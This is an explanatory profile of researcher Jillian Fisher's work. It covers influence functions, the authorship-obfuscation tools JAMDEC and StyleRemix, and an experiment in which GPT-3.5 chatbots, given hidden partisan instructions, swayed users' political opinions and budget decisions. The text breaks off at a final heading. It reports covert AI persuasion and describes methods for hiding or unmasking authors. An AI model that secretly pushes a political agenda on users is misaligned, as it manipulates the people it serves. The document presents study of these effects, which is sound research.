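# Jillian Fisher: her research on politically biased AI, plural values and authorship privacy

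## Who is Jillian Fisher, and how did she come from statistics to AI?

Jillian Fisher is a statistician who studies how AI affects its users and how developers can control what it writes. She completed a PhD in statistics at the University of Washington in 2025. She is best known for an experiment in which politically biased chatbots shifted people's opinions and budget decisions, and for a paper arguing that developers can approximate political neutrality in AI but never reach it. She has also built software that disguises who wrote a text.

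Nearly all of this work concerns large language models (LLMs), which people use to write and converse. An LLM is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. With only this training, it is awkward to use, since it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering. Developers therefore train it further to follow instructions, a stage called post-training. Post-training is one of the main tools of alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend and in keeping with their values.

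### Education and early work

Before moving into computing, Fisher earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and psychology from the University of Texas at Austin (2015) and a master's in statistics from Texas A&M University (2019), according to *Jillian Fisher CV*. Her publications reflect her background in psychology. The earliest one she lists in *Conference Proceedings* is a 2017 pilot trial of a treatment to help smokers quit, on which she was the fifth of eight authors. The trial was randomized and had a placebo group, and the chatbot experiment eight years later also compares a treated group with a control group.

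Fisher's first jobs in data analysis, described in an older CV, were internships at two grocery companies and didn't involve language. At H-E-B, a Texas chain, she analyzed exit data on more than 12,000 warehouse employees and designed a survey experiment on how the company assesses talent. She then interned at Whole Foods in the summer of 2020, just before starting her doctorate that August.

Fisher did three more internships during her PhD. From June 2021 to June 2022 she worked at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, where she says she doubled the accuracy of its hiring forecast. She spent the summer of 2022 at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a research institute in Seattle, leading a project on whether language models can give advice that people would endorse. The project used models with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and user studies on Amazon Mechanical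 Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In the summer of 2024 she was at Meta in New York, developing a measure of how well Instagram advertisements fit their context and helping to design a study with more than 2,000 people. The AI2 project is closest to her later research because it tested a language model against ordinary users' judgment.

### Advisors in two departments

Yejin Choi, a computer scientist known for work on common sense in language models, advised Fisher throughout the doctorate. Choi was then a professor at Washington's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science and Engineering. She also oversaw Mosaic, the AI2 team that Fisher joined as an intern, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Yejin Choi*. She became a MacArthur Fellow in 2022. On her Washington page, Choi announced a post as senior director at the chip company NVIDIA and a move to Stanford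 University from 2025. At Stanford, she is a professor of computer science and a senior fellow at the university's institute for human-centered AI. She still co-chaired Fisher's doctoral committee in 2025.

Choi took a risk by accepting Fisher, a statistics student who had never taken a computer science course. Fisher (2025) thanks Choi for accepting her in the acknowledgments of her dissertation, *Statistical Methods toward Trustworthy AI*.

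Fisher at first named Zaid Harchaoui as her advisor on the statistics side. He co-wrote both her paper on influence functions and StyleRemix, one of her two programs for disguising authorship. Later versions of her CV instead list Thomas Richardson, who co-wrote the chatbot experiment. Fisher also credits Krishna Pillutla, another co-author of the influence paper, with teaching her much of the craft in her early years.

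### Influence functions: the first doctoral paper

An analyst who suspects that a single faulty record is driving a result can remove it, refit the model and compare. This is impractical with thousands of records and a model that takes hours to fit. An influence function estimates the change without refitting. The idea goes back to Frank Hampel's 1968 doctoral dissertation, and Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg gave the usual formula in 1982. In *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022) worked out how far one can trust these estimates when data are limited. They presented the paper at AISTATS 2023, a conference on AI and statistics.

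Fitting a model means choosing parameters, written θ, that make the average loss as small as possible. The loss ℓ(z, θ) measures how badly the model fits a data point z. Now move a small share ε of the total weight from the existing data to the point z. The best parameters shift by roughly ε times I(z), where

I(z) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

The term ∇ℓ(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss at z, which gives the direction in which that loss rises fastest as the parameters change, and how steeply it rises. H is the Hessian of the average loss, the matrix of its second derivatives at the fitted parameters. It measures curvature, or how sharply the overall fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. A single point can shift the parameters a long way where the curvature is weak, but only a little where it is strong, because there the rest of the data constrain them tightly. The minus sign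 appears because the parameters shift in the direction that reduces the loss at z.

The simplest example is a mean. Suppose 100 values average 10, and a new point at 30 gets a weight of 0.01, leaving 0.99 for the original values. The mean is the number θ that minimizes the average of ½(z − θ)². At z = 30 and θ = 10, the gradient is 10 − 30 = −20. The second derivative is 1, so H = 1 and I(30) = 20. Multiplying by the weight gives 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, so the mean moves from 10 to 10.2. Calculating the new mean directly gives the same result: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 30 = 10.2. The match is exact because this loss has the same curvature everywhere. In logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, the curvature changes as the parameters move, so the formula is an approximation.

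Sampling adds another source of error, because the influence computed from a sample only estimates the value that the whole population would give. Earlier theory dealt mainly with what happens as samples grow without limit, which is little help to someone with 500 records. Fisher and colleagues proved a bound for finite samples. Once the sample passes a certain minimum size, the squared gap between the estimated and true influence is, with high probability, at most a constant divided by the number of data points, n. The bound on the gap itself therefore shrinks like 1/√n, so four times as much data roughly halves it.

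That constant grows when the average loss is nearly flat in some direction. It also grows with the effective dimension, which compares how much the gradients vary from point to point with the curvature of the loss. The number of parameters enters only through a logarithm, so a model with many parameters does not necessarily need far more data for a reliable diagnosis. In unfavorable cases, though, the effective dimension can exceed the number of parameters.

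For a model with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries, which makes it impractical to build, let alone invert. Practitioners instead approximate the answer with step-by-step algorithms. Fisher and colleagues added the error from stopping these algorithms early to the error from having limited data, and the sum changes the usual advice about which algorithm to pick. On a fixed data set, a refined method called SVRG reaches a precise answer much faster than plain stochastic gradient descent, which uses one data point at a time. But precision beyond what the sample supports is wasted, so the two methods need a similar amount of work to estimate the population value.

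The same paper extends the analysis from single data points to groups. In 2020, Tamara Broderick and colleagues had proposed a way to find the small subset of data whose removal would change a result the most, which can be used to check whether a conclusion depends on a handful of cases. Fisher and colleagues proved that the method's estimate also converges to its population value, at nearly the same rate.

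On simulated data, the error fell at the rate the theory predicted. On real data, from a study of Medicaid in Oregon and a study of cash transfers, the error stayed within the bound in every case, but its rate of decline was close to the prediction in only one of three analyses. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that the researchers had to treat the full data set as if it were the population.

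The proofs cover generalized linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, but not the deep neural networks behind LLMs, so the paper's two tests on small language models are exploratory. For a model answering factual questions, the error fell about tenfold as the training set grew from 40 to 300 examples. For a model continuing passages of text, more data made no clear difference and the estimates were noisy. This is plausible, since an open-ended continuation rarely depends on any one training example.

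For a test question about whether a character named Goldmoon was male or female, one of the most influential training questions was about the gender of a Jacques Rivard and had the opposite answer. The method tended to pick out questions of the same form when the training set was small, and found questions on the same topic when it was larger.

The paper earned an honorable mention in the American Statistical Association's 2023 student competition for statistical learning and data science. By then Fisher had already begun applying influence functions to AI. In 2022 Fisher spoke at the Joint Statistical Meetings, a large annual statistics conference, about using them to edit language models.

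### From diagnosis to people

The later papers needed other kinds of expertise. Fisher lists twelve conference papers, all co-authored with Choi, and is first author of six. She was one of several contributors to the other six, which matters when assigning credit, especially for the work on pluralistic alignment (alignment that serves people with differing values).

Taylor Sorensen, also at Washington, led much of that work. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) examined how post-training affects models on tasks with no single correct answer, such as predicting a particular person's survey response from some of their earlier answers. Fisher was fifth of eight authors. The usual post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7, though on tests of general ability it mostly helped or made no difference. The team's remedy is to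 train on many answers from the same person or process, so that the model learns a range of responses and adjusts to the examples it is given. On new tasks, models trained this way usually matched the originals from before post-training and sometimes did better.

Shangbin Feng and Yulia Tsvetkov, who work on natural language processing (the branch of computing that deals with human language), joined Fisher on both political papers, as did Jennifer Pan, a political scientist. Katharina Reinecke, a co-author of the chatbot experiment, comes from human-computer interaction, the study of how people behave when they use software. A statistician and a language-modeling group could build a biased chatbot, but they probably could not have run that experiment alone, which also required political science to choose issues on which partisans differ and interaction design to make volunteers' conversations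 with the chatbot believable.

Fisher gathered the six first-author papers into her dissertation, *Statistical Methods toward Trustworthy AI: From Diagnosis to Controllability and Societal Impact*. Richardson and Choi chaired the committee, and Tsvetkov, Pan and Kathleen Kerr were its other members. The influence paper forms the part on diagnosis. The part on control contains the two programs for disguising authorship, JAMDEC and StyleRemix, and a 2025 robotics paper that Fisher led jointly with Chan Young Park. In the robotics paper, small models that handle both images and text criticize and revise their own step-by-step plans. The two political papers form the last part, on societal impact.

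Some biographies, including *Dr. Jillian Fisher*, her guest page for the podcast The AI Fundamentalists, say her doctorate is in statistics and computer science. The dissertation's title page lists only statistics, though her research plainly belongs to both fields. Public pages up to August 2026 describe her as a PhD graduate and an AI safety and statistics researcher, but none names an employer.

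## Can software hide who wrote a text?

Software that rewrites a text can often hide its author from a program trained to compare writing styles. It is much less reliable against the newest LLMs, which also use the text's subject matter to identify the author. In 2024, before those models existed, Fisher led two papers on authorship obfuscation, which means rewriting a text so that nobody can identify its author, while keeping its meaning. The opposing task, identifying who wrote a text from its style, is called authorship attribution.

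A scientist who reviews a rival's paper anonymously may fear retaliation, and someone asking for help in a mental health forum may not want an employer to find the post. Removing the name isn't enough, because habits such as sentence length and the use of small words like "if" and "up" can still identify the writer.

### Three tests of success

In *JAMDEC*, Fisher, Lu and colleagues (2024) judge a rewritten text by three tests: an attribution program should fail to identify the author, the content should stay the same, and the language should be grammatical and natural. Passing any one test is easy, but passing all three together is difficult. For example, scrambling the words hides the author well but makes the text ungrammatical, and leaving the text unchanged keeps all its content but does nothing to hide the author.

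The usual measure of concealment is the drop rate, or how far an attribution program's accuracy falls once software has rewritten the texts:

drop rate = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

If a program names the right author for 80 of 100 original texts but 60 of their rewritten versions, the drop rate is (80 − 60) / 80 = 0.25. A negative value means the program did better after the rewriting. This formula comes from Fisher's second paper. The JAMDEC paper describes its drop rate only in words, so figures from the two papers are not strictly comparable.

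### JAMDEC: many rewrites from a small model

JAMDEC appeared at NAACL, a major conference on language processing. It works sentence by sentence and needs no other writing by the author.

The program first extracts keywords that carry the content. One method picks the words closest in meaning to the whole sentence, and two others pick the words that a language model is least able to predict. One of these methods kept "stated," "needs," "of," "transfer" and "calcium" from a sentence about how long the body needs to move calcium to a fracture.

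Next, a small language model writes many new versions of the sentence word by word, keeping the best partial versions at each step. On its own, this procedure, called beam search, produces near-copies of one sentence. JAMDEC therefore ranks versions higher if they include the keywords, to preserve the content, and lower if they repeat words that other versions have already used, to vary the wording.

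Finally, the program filters the candidates. One model estimates whether each candidate agrees in meaning with the original sentence, and another scores its grammar. If no candidate passes, the program keeps the original sentence. The basic version of JAMDEC did this for 47% of the sentences in essays by ten authors.

The small model is GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. Writers who run it on their own computers can rewrite a confidential text without disclosing the original to a commercial chatbot company that may keep it.

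On the ten-author essays, JAMDEC's drop rate was 0.44 against the attribution program ENS and −0.03 against another, BertAA. ENS combines the votes of ten classifiers that use features such as word length and the frequency of function words. BertAA is a neural network that takes the text itself as input. BertAA had less accuracy to lose, since it identified only 57% of the original essays correctly, compared with 82% for ENS. With just 49 test essays, a change of −0.03 amounts to one or two texts. Even so, the gap shows that a good result against one program is weak evidence of a good result against another, and a writer can't know which one an adversary will use.

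An adversary who knows about the rewriting is even harder to fool. Fisher and colleagues also trained attribution programs on rewritten essays by three authors. JAMDEC's drop rate was 0.04 against a program trained on both originals and rewrites, and −0.03 against one trained only on rewrites.

The team used the same three-author set to compare JAMDEC with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model more than 100 times larger. Their overall task score averages the drop rate, meaning score and grammar score. With ENS as the attribution program, JAMDEC scored 0.57 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.59. The near-tie is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-3.5 had twice the drop rate (0.23 against 0.11) and JAMDEC caught up mainly on grammar. Averaging also rewards leaving a text unchanged. An unchanged text with a drop rate of 0, a meaning score of 1 and a grammar score of 0.8 would score 0.6, higher than either system.

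### StyleRemix: changing what is distinctive

Fisher's second program, StyleRemix, starts from the particular author's habits. Fisher and Skyler Hallinan shared first authorship of *StyleRemix* (2024), which they and their colleagues presented at EMNLP, another large language-processing conference. Their overall score multiplies the three measures instead of averaging them, so a text that hides nothing scores zero.

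StyleRemix measures style along seven axes: length, use of function words, school grade level, formality, sarcasm, active or passive voice, and type of writing. The first six axes have two directions each, such as more or less formal. Type of writing has four (persuasive, descriptive, narrative and expository), for a total of 16 directions.

For each of the 16 directions, the team trained a LoRA adapter for Meta's Llama-3 8B. A LoRA adapter is a small add-on module that changes a model's behavior while the model's own parameters stay fixed. For training examples, the team had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite 1,500 texts in each direction, and they released the resulting 24,000 texts as a dataset called DISC.

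To disguise an author, StyleRemix compares that author's measurements with the average for a group of authors. It selects the axes on which the author stands out most, and adds the adapters that push the text back toward the average. The distance from the average, in standard deviations, sets the weight of each adapter:

| Distance from the average | Adapter weight |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 standard deviation | 0.7 |
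| Over 1, up to 2 | 0.9 |
| Over 2, up to 3 | 1.2 |
| Over 3 | 1.5 |

Suppose the group averages 18 words per sentence, with a standard deviation of 4, and one author averages 27.2. That author is (27.2 − 18) / 4 = 2.3 standard deviations above the average, so StyleRemix would add the adapter for shorter text with a weight of 1.2. The user can see which habits the program is changing and override its choices. But with five or more adapters, grammar scores fell by about 16%.

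For testing, the team built AuthorMix, a collection of more than 30,000 paragraphs by 14 authors. It includes speeches by George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Donald Trump, novels by Ernest Hemingway, F. Scott Fitzgerald and Virginia Woolf, scholarly essays, and blogs. The drop rates below are percentages, and StyleRemix's are from its best version in each category.

| Texts | StyleRemix | JAMDEC | Llama-3 70B |
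|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 41.2 | 29.2 | 16.8 |
| Novels | 35.6 | 24.9 | 11.3 |
| Scholarly essays | 11.5 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| Blogs | 42.0 | 56.4 | 18.9 |

In every category, StyleRemix beat a general model almost nine times the size of its own base model. But a 41.2% drop in attribution accuracy is far from anonymity. The attribution programs averaged 94% accuracy on the original texts, so the drop leaves them at about 55%, compared with 33% for random guessing among three presidents.

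JAMDEC hid bloggers' identities better than StyleRemix did but lost much more of what they had written. Its content score on blogs was 45.1 out of 100, against 74.2 for the best version of StyleRemix.

No method worked well on the scholarly essays. Even the method that produced the 11.5% drop had a grammar score of only 44.7, while most of the general models scored around 65. A likely reason is that each essayist kept to one topic, such as identity theft or Portuguese slavery in Africa. A program that analyzes the words can learn to link each topic to its author, and a faithful rewrite has to keep the topic.

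Human raters judged StyleRemix more favorably, giving it 83% for concealment and the best overall score. But its prose could be odd. It rewrote a blogger's "I was surprised, but not complaining lol" as "Initially, I experienced a notable degree of surprise," and needlessly used "significantly" twice in the same passage.

### Does rewriting still protect anyone?

These results are from 2024. The attribution programs in both papers were small, and they chose among at most ten known authors after training on samples from each. Against that kind of adversary, rewriting still works and has improved. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) had a small open model describe an author's style from five samples and then rewrite texts to suppress it. For nine writers of online reviews, the attribution program's F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications, fell from 77 to 21. When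 the adversary retrained the program on rewritten reviews, the score was still only 35.

Other recent work supports StyleRemix's premise that the same changes won't hide every author. *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025) found that asking an LLM to hide the author protected some people well and others hardly at all, and that targeting each author's identifying features narrowed the gap. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses an attribution system's reasoning about a text to guide the rewriting.

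The larger change since 2024 is that LLMs can identify people from the content of their writing. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave summaries of 338 users' posts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to an LLM that could search the web, after removing names and other direct identifiers. The LLM correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it offered were right. These users had publicly linked their real identities, so they were probably easier to find than people who take care to hide.

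Scientific writing can also reveal who wrote it. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, showed a model only a paper's title and abstract and asked it to choose the author from five candidates. The model was right 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and 11% for twenty graduate researchers.

The latest models can identify an author without a list of candidates. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time, without web access or writing samples. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, although neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public. It also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments.

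Desai and colleagues then tested rewriting as a defense. They asked Google's Gemini 4 Argon to disguise each text's style while preserving its content, then used two models to attribute the rewritten texts. With one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, accuracy fell from 16.8% to 10.4% on Reddit comments, but only from 34.7% to 31.4% on research papers. Rewriting worked best on private peer reviews, where accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%. The team didn't test JAMDEC or StyleRemix, or use the stronger Fable 5.2 to attribute the rewritten texts.

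A writer's protection depends largely on how familiar that writer is to the model. Opus 5.5 did not identify the author of any of the 91 stories by writers unknown to it, so those writers were safe from this method without any rewriting. For 34 stories by writers it rated as very familiar, it named the correct author of 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterward. Rewriting therefore does little for widely published writers, who are the most exposed.

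Disguising a text's style can still defeat a simple attribution program and makes identification by an LLM less certain, but it can't guarantee anonymity against a frontier model. Better rewriting may not solve this, because the software must also preserve the content that identifies the author. A writer in real danger would have to leave out revealing facts and opinions as well.

### The misuse objection

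Fisher and her co-authors acknowledge that the same software could help spammers, let people post hateful comments without being accountable, or hide the origin of stolen creative work. In the JAMDEC paper, they urge users to think critically before using such methods. The StyleRemix paper answers that the purpose is to protect people in sensitive situations, and that any method of this kind carries this risk.

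This answer is weak, since the team released the code for both programs and neither paper proposes a safeguard against abuse. But the case for releasing them has grown stronger. Anyone can now ask a public chatbot to disguise a text, so withholding these programs would barely hinder a spammer. Meanwhile, people with good reasons to stay anonymous face much better tools for identifying them.

The JAMDEC paper also warns that the method's grammar filter favors standard English, so it could erase features of African American English from an honest user's text.

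### Finding traces of training data

JAMDEC treats the least predictable words as the most informative, and a later paper uses the same idea to identify texts a closed model was trained on. In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, presented at NAACL, Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025) hide a surprising word in a passage and ask the model to restore it. Fisher was second of nine authors. In one novel, a character tells someone they are so far outside her inner circle that "you're basically a hexagon." The word is hard to guess from the context, so a model that supplies it has probably memorized the passage. When the method flagged passages of fiction as memorized by GPT-4, it was right about 82% of the time, compared with 57% for the common technique of asking the model to continue a passage. On New York Times articles,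 it was right 65% of the time. The method can miss many training texts, because a model may not have memorized them, and companies can train models not to reproduce memorized passages. An error rate of 18% is also high for evidence in a copyright case. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, have since developed a method that keeps the share of false identifications below a chosen limit.

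## Do politically biased chatbots change people's opinions and decisions?

Politically biased chatbots do change people's opinions and decisions, at least in the minutes after a conversation. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* that Democrats and Republicans who talked with a biased chatbot usually moved toward its position, even when it argued against their own party. Fisher led the nine-author team and took part in every stage, from design to writing. The team presented the paper in July 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

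Many people now ask chatbots about politics. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, cites a March 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans said they get news from AI at least occasionally, and 39% said they had used it at least rarely to understand politics.

### Three versions of one chatbot

The team recruited 299 US adults, 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats, through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Each person was randomly assigned a liberal, conservative or neutral version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and used it for both tasks. The team revealed the possible bias only afterward and offered to delete anyone's data, but nobody accepted.

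All three versions ran on the same model and differed only in a hidden instruction that the software added to every message. The conservative instruction began "Respond as a radical right US Republican," gave the position to take, and banned giveaway words such as "Republican." The liberal instruction mirrored it, and the neutral instruction was to answer as "a neutral US citizen."

To check the versions, the team gave them the Political Compass Test, a 62-question survey of economic and social views. The neutral version refused to take a stance on 76% of the questions, compared with 6% for the conservative version and none for the liberal one. Experiments with bias this strong can show whether a chatbot can sway people, but they are a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary chatbot with a mild bias.

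### Opinions on unfamiliar topics

In the first task, each participant discussed two obscure topics, one that conservatives tend to support and one that liberals tend to support. The conservative topic was either covenant marriage, which requires counseling beforehand and restricts divorce, or unilateralism, the policy of acting abroad without regard to other countries. The liberal topic was either the Lacey Act of 1900, which penalizes illegal trade in wildlife and plants, or zoning that allows apartment buildings.

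Participants rated their agreement with a statement about the topic, sent the chatbot 3 to 20 messages, and then rated the statement again. Most treated the chatbot as a search engine. About 81% opened by asking what the topic was, and only about 6% asked for its opinion.

The table compares each group's change in opinion with that of members of the same party who used the neutral version. The figures are coefficients from ordinal logistic regression, a method for outcomes that fall in ordered categories. Positive numbers mean a more conservative shift than in the neutral group, and negative numbers a more liberal one. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

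| Participants and topic | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative topic | −0.85* | 0.98* |
| Republicans, conservative topic | −0.79* | 0.19 |
| Democrats, liberal topic | 0.01 | 1.44* |
| Republicans, liberal topic | 0.20 | 1.42* |

The figure of 0.98 for Democrats who discussed a conservative topic with the conservative version is on a logarithmic scale, so it corresponds to an odds ratio of e^0.98, or about 2.7. For any cutoff between smaller and larger conservative shifts, the odds of a shift above it were about 2.7 times as high as with the neutral version. If one in three Democrats in the neutral group exceeded a given cutoff (odds of 0.5), the odds with the conservative version would be about 1.33, so 57% would exceed it.

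Three of the eight results are null, probably because those participants' support could not rise much further. Republicans already favored the conservative topics, so the conservative version could hardly increase their support (a ceiling effect). On the liberal topics, even the neutral version increased support in both parties, so the liberal version could add little.

According to the paper, this liberal pull arose because obscure issues have several sides and party leaders have not told voters which one matters. A conservative might come to like the Lacey Act for its criminal penalties, for example. The model's own lean may also have contributed. Whatever the cause, the comparison group was also influenced, so the coefficients compare a biased conversation with a supposedly neutral one, not with no conversation at all.

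Fisher and colleagues argue that their results challenge earlier findings that deeply held political beliefs resist change. The task tests this only weakly, because more than half of the participants in each party had no prior knowledge of their topics, so for many the chatbot was shaping a first opinion. When the team reran the analysis on only the participants without prior knowledge, the results were similar, except that the liberal version's effect on Republicans was no longer significant.

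One Republican participant, for example, liked the idea of apartment zoning because it would give renters more choice. The conservative chatbot replied that opponents worry about traffic, crowding and property values, and repeated these concerns when the participant pushed back. By the end of the conversation, the participant no longer supported the zoning.

### Dividing a city budget

In the second task, participants imagined being a mayor with leftover money to divide among education, welfare, public safety and veteran services. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and then submitted a final one. Hidden instructions told the conservative version to favor more funding for safety and veterans, and the liberal version to favor more for education and welfare.

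The average changes were largest when the chatbot opposed the participant's party. These changes are listed below in percentage points of the budget, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Service | Democrats, conservative version | Republicans, liberal version |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4) | +5.0 (2.6 to 7.4) |
| Welfare | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | +3.4 (1.7 to 5.2) |
| Public safety | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9) |
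| Veterans | +5.5 (3.0 to 8.0) | −1.8 (−4.4 to 0.7) |

These numbers compare each person's first and final budgets. Some of the change might have happened with any chatbot, so the team also compared each group with people who used the neutral version. Of the 16 comparisons, 12 were significant. The four exceptions are all in this table: welfare in both columns, public safety among Democrats and veterans among Republicans. GeekWire, a technology news site, illustrated the study with one of these exceptions, Democrats who gave more to public safety after talking with the conservative version. The 16 results also aren't independent, because the shares must add up to 100 and a gain for one service means a loss for another.

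When the chatbot's bias matched the participant's own politics, all eight comparisons were significant. One Democrat started with 25% in each category, followed the liberal chatbot's advice, and ended with 35% for education, 35% for welfare, 20% for veterans and 10% for safety.

The budget task gives stronger evidence of influence than the opinion task, but it measures something slightly different. Nearly half of the participants (48%) asked the chatbot what it thought of the allocation, and no real money was at stake, so some may have deferred to its advice on a question they didn't care much about.

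### Was it the framing?

Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress, such as security or fairness. To study how the three versions argued, the team had GPT-4 label the budget conversations. They found no significant difference between the versions in persuasion techniques, such as repetition or appeals to authority (p = 0.07), and got the same result with a second list of techniques.

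The framing did differ (p ≤ 0.001). Compared with the neutral version, the conservative one focused more on security, health and safety, and the liberal one more on fairness and the economy. Researchers checked 5% of the conversations and found about 95% of the labels reasonable, but they did not check whether GPT-4 had missed any techniques.

None of this shows that framing caused the shifts. A chatbot instructed to seek money for public safety can hardly avoid talking about security, so the framing and the recommendation always appeared together. Participants may have responded to the recommendation alone. Separating the two effects would require chatbots that recommend the same budget for different reasons.

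Press coverage tended to leave out this problem. GeekWire wrote that framing "proved more impactful than persuasion," though the team never compared the two. The psychology news site PsyPost also said the chatbots were so persuasive because of framing (Petrova, 2025, *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions*). The paper's own wording is partly to blame, since its discussion describes the framing choices as "influencing participant decisions."

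A later experiment, which PsyPost also covered, comes closer to testing framing. Its 1,912 participants read short, factually accurate summaries of two historical events, including the Seattle General Strike of 1919. The summaries differed in slant and influenced readers' political opinions.

### Newer models and lasting effects

GPT-3.5-turbo dates from 2023, but larger experiments with other chatbots have since confirmed that a short conversation can shift political views. Smithsonian Magazine describes one with roughly 2,300 US voters before the 2024 election. Donald Trump supporters who talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved almost four points toward her on a 100-point scale.

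*Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, a New York Times article by Myers and Rosenbluth, covers two studies from the journals *Nature* and *Science*. In one study, a brief conversation with a trained chatbot was about four times as persuasive as a traditional television advertisement.

Outside experts who discussed this research with Scientific American stressed the role of evidence. The philosopher Adina Roskies found it encouraging that evidence persuades people better than emotion does, but warned that apparent facts, accurate or not, sway people. Fisher has since addressed the role of information too. The show notes for Monitaur's *Exploring political bias and persuasion in LLMs with Dr. Jillian Fisher*, a podcast interview she gave after her PhD, list "information packing" and framing as ways that models persuade.

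In most of these studies, researchers told the chatbot to take a side. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had people discuss policy proposals with GPT-5 and five other popular models, without telling the models to persuade them. A control group talked about travel. The policy discussions still shifted opinions, though by less than in studies that told the models to persuade, and about 44% of the people who discussed policy said their views had changed.

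The shifts also tended to match those from earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens study balanced material and debate it before answering. So a chatbot that changes someone's mind may have given them information they would also have found persuasive in a fair debate, rather than manipulated them.

Fisher's team measured opinions only right after the conversation, so the experiment can't show whether the shifts lasted. Katharina Reinecke, one of the study's two senior authors, worried in the university's press release, *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people’s political views* (2025), that if a few minutes have this effect, years of use might do much more. No study has yet directly tested whether the shifts last or whether years of use would increase them.

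### Does knowing about AI protect people?

Fisher's main public message is that education can protect users. She told GeekWire that it "could be a robust way to mitigate these effects" however biased a model is. According to the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, she reported at a conference in March 2025 that people who knew more about language models seemed less likely to change their minds. She also discussed the study on KUOW, a Seattle public radio station, in *Making political decisions with the help of voter guides, pamphlets and... ChatGPT?*.

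Her own data give this claim little support. In the experiment, 49 Democrats and 71 Republicans said they knew more about AI than most people. The Democrats among them were also younger than the others, and the Republicans were more often men and had more education. Any of these differences could explain a different response to the chatbot.

A more basic problem is that the published models don't test whether knowledge weakens the bias. That would require an interaction term, which lets the chatbot's effect differ between people with more and less knowledge, but the models include knowledge only as a separate control variable. Their clearest result, a coefficient of −0.79 for Democrats on conservative topics (p = 0.01), means that knowledgeable Democrats shifted in a more liberal direction on average, whichever version of the chatbot they used. That would mean resisting the conservative version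 but following the liberal one further. The other 11 comparisons were not significant at the 5% level.

Noticing the bias made no detectable difference to how much it influenced people. Of those who had used a biased version, 54% said it was probably or definitely biased. Petrova reported that they were "just as influenced" as the others, which is too strong because the groups were small, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge, and this analysis has no interaction term either. People were also asked about bias only after both tasks, so their answers don't show whether they noticed it in time to resist it.

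A better test is to warn a random subset of people about bias before they talk to the chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) did this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, publishing their hypothesis and analysis plan before the experiment. They used ChatGPT to try to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party, with details of the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive. Their agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 points on a five-step scale, compared with 1.20 points without a warning, so the warning cut persuasion by 28%.

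This doesn't contradict Fisher's null result, because the two designs differ in several ways:

| | Fisher and colleagues | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew of a bias | People who noticed it themselves | People chosen at random for a warning |
| When | Asked after both tasks | Warned before the conversation |
| Kind of bias | Any bias | Bias against their own party |
| What the chatbot argued | A partisan position | The consensus view of economists |

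The chatbot in the same study had instructions to be truthful, so the warning made people more resistant to accurate information. It also slightly lowered their trust in AI. A milder notice that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them had no detectable effect.

General warnings can work if they mention persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, using GPT-4.1 and the newer Grok 4.5. Some participants read a short text warning that people can prompt LLMs to persuade or manipulate, and that the answers may be selective. Across both experiments, warnings cut political persuasion by 48% without significantly reducing trust in AI. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference.

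In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) went beyond a short warning and tested a lesson in which people play the part of a model being trained. People who took the lesson had 42% lower odds of being persuaded to give money or choose a promoted hotel than people who watched a video on the history of AI. But the study had only 274 participants, the result was barely significant (p = 0.045), and none of the tasks was political.

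Other people's experiments therefore support Fisher's idea better than her own do, but "robust" still overstates the evidence. Even in the best political result, about half of the effect remained, and that conversation came straight after the warning. Fisher told GeekWire that the team would study education next, but she does not appear to have published that study yet.

### Could biased chatbots bridge political divides?

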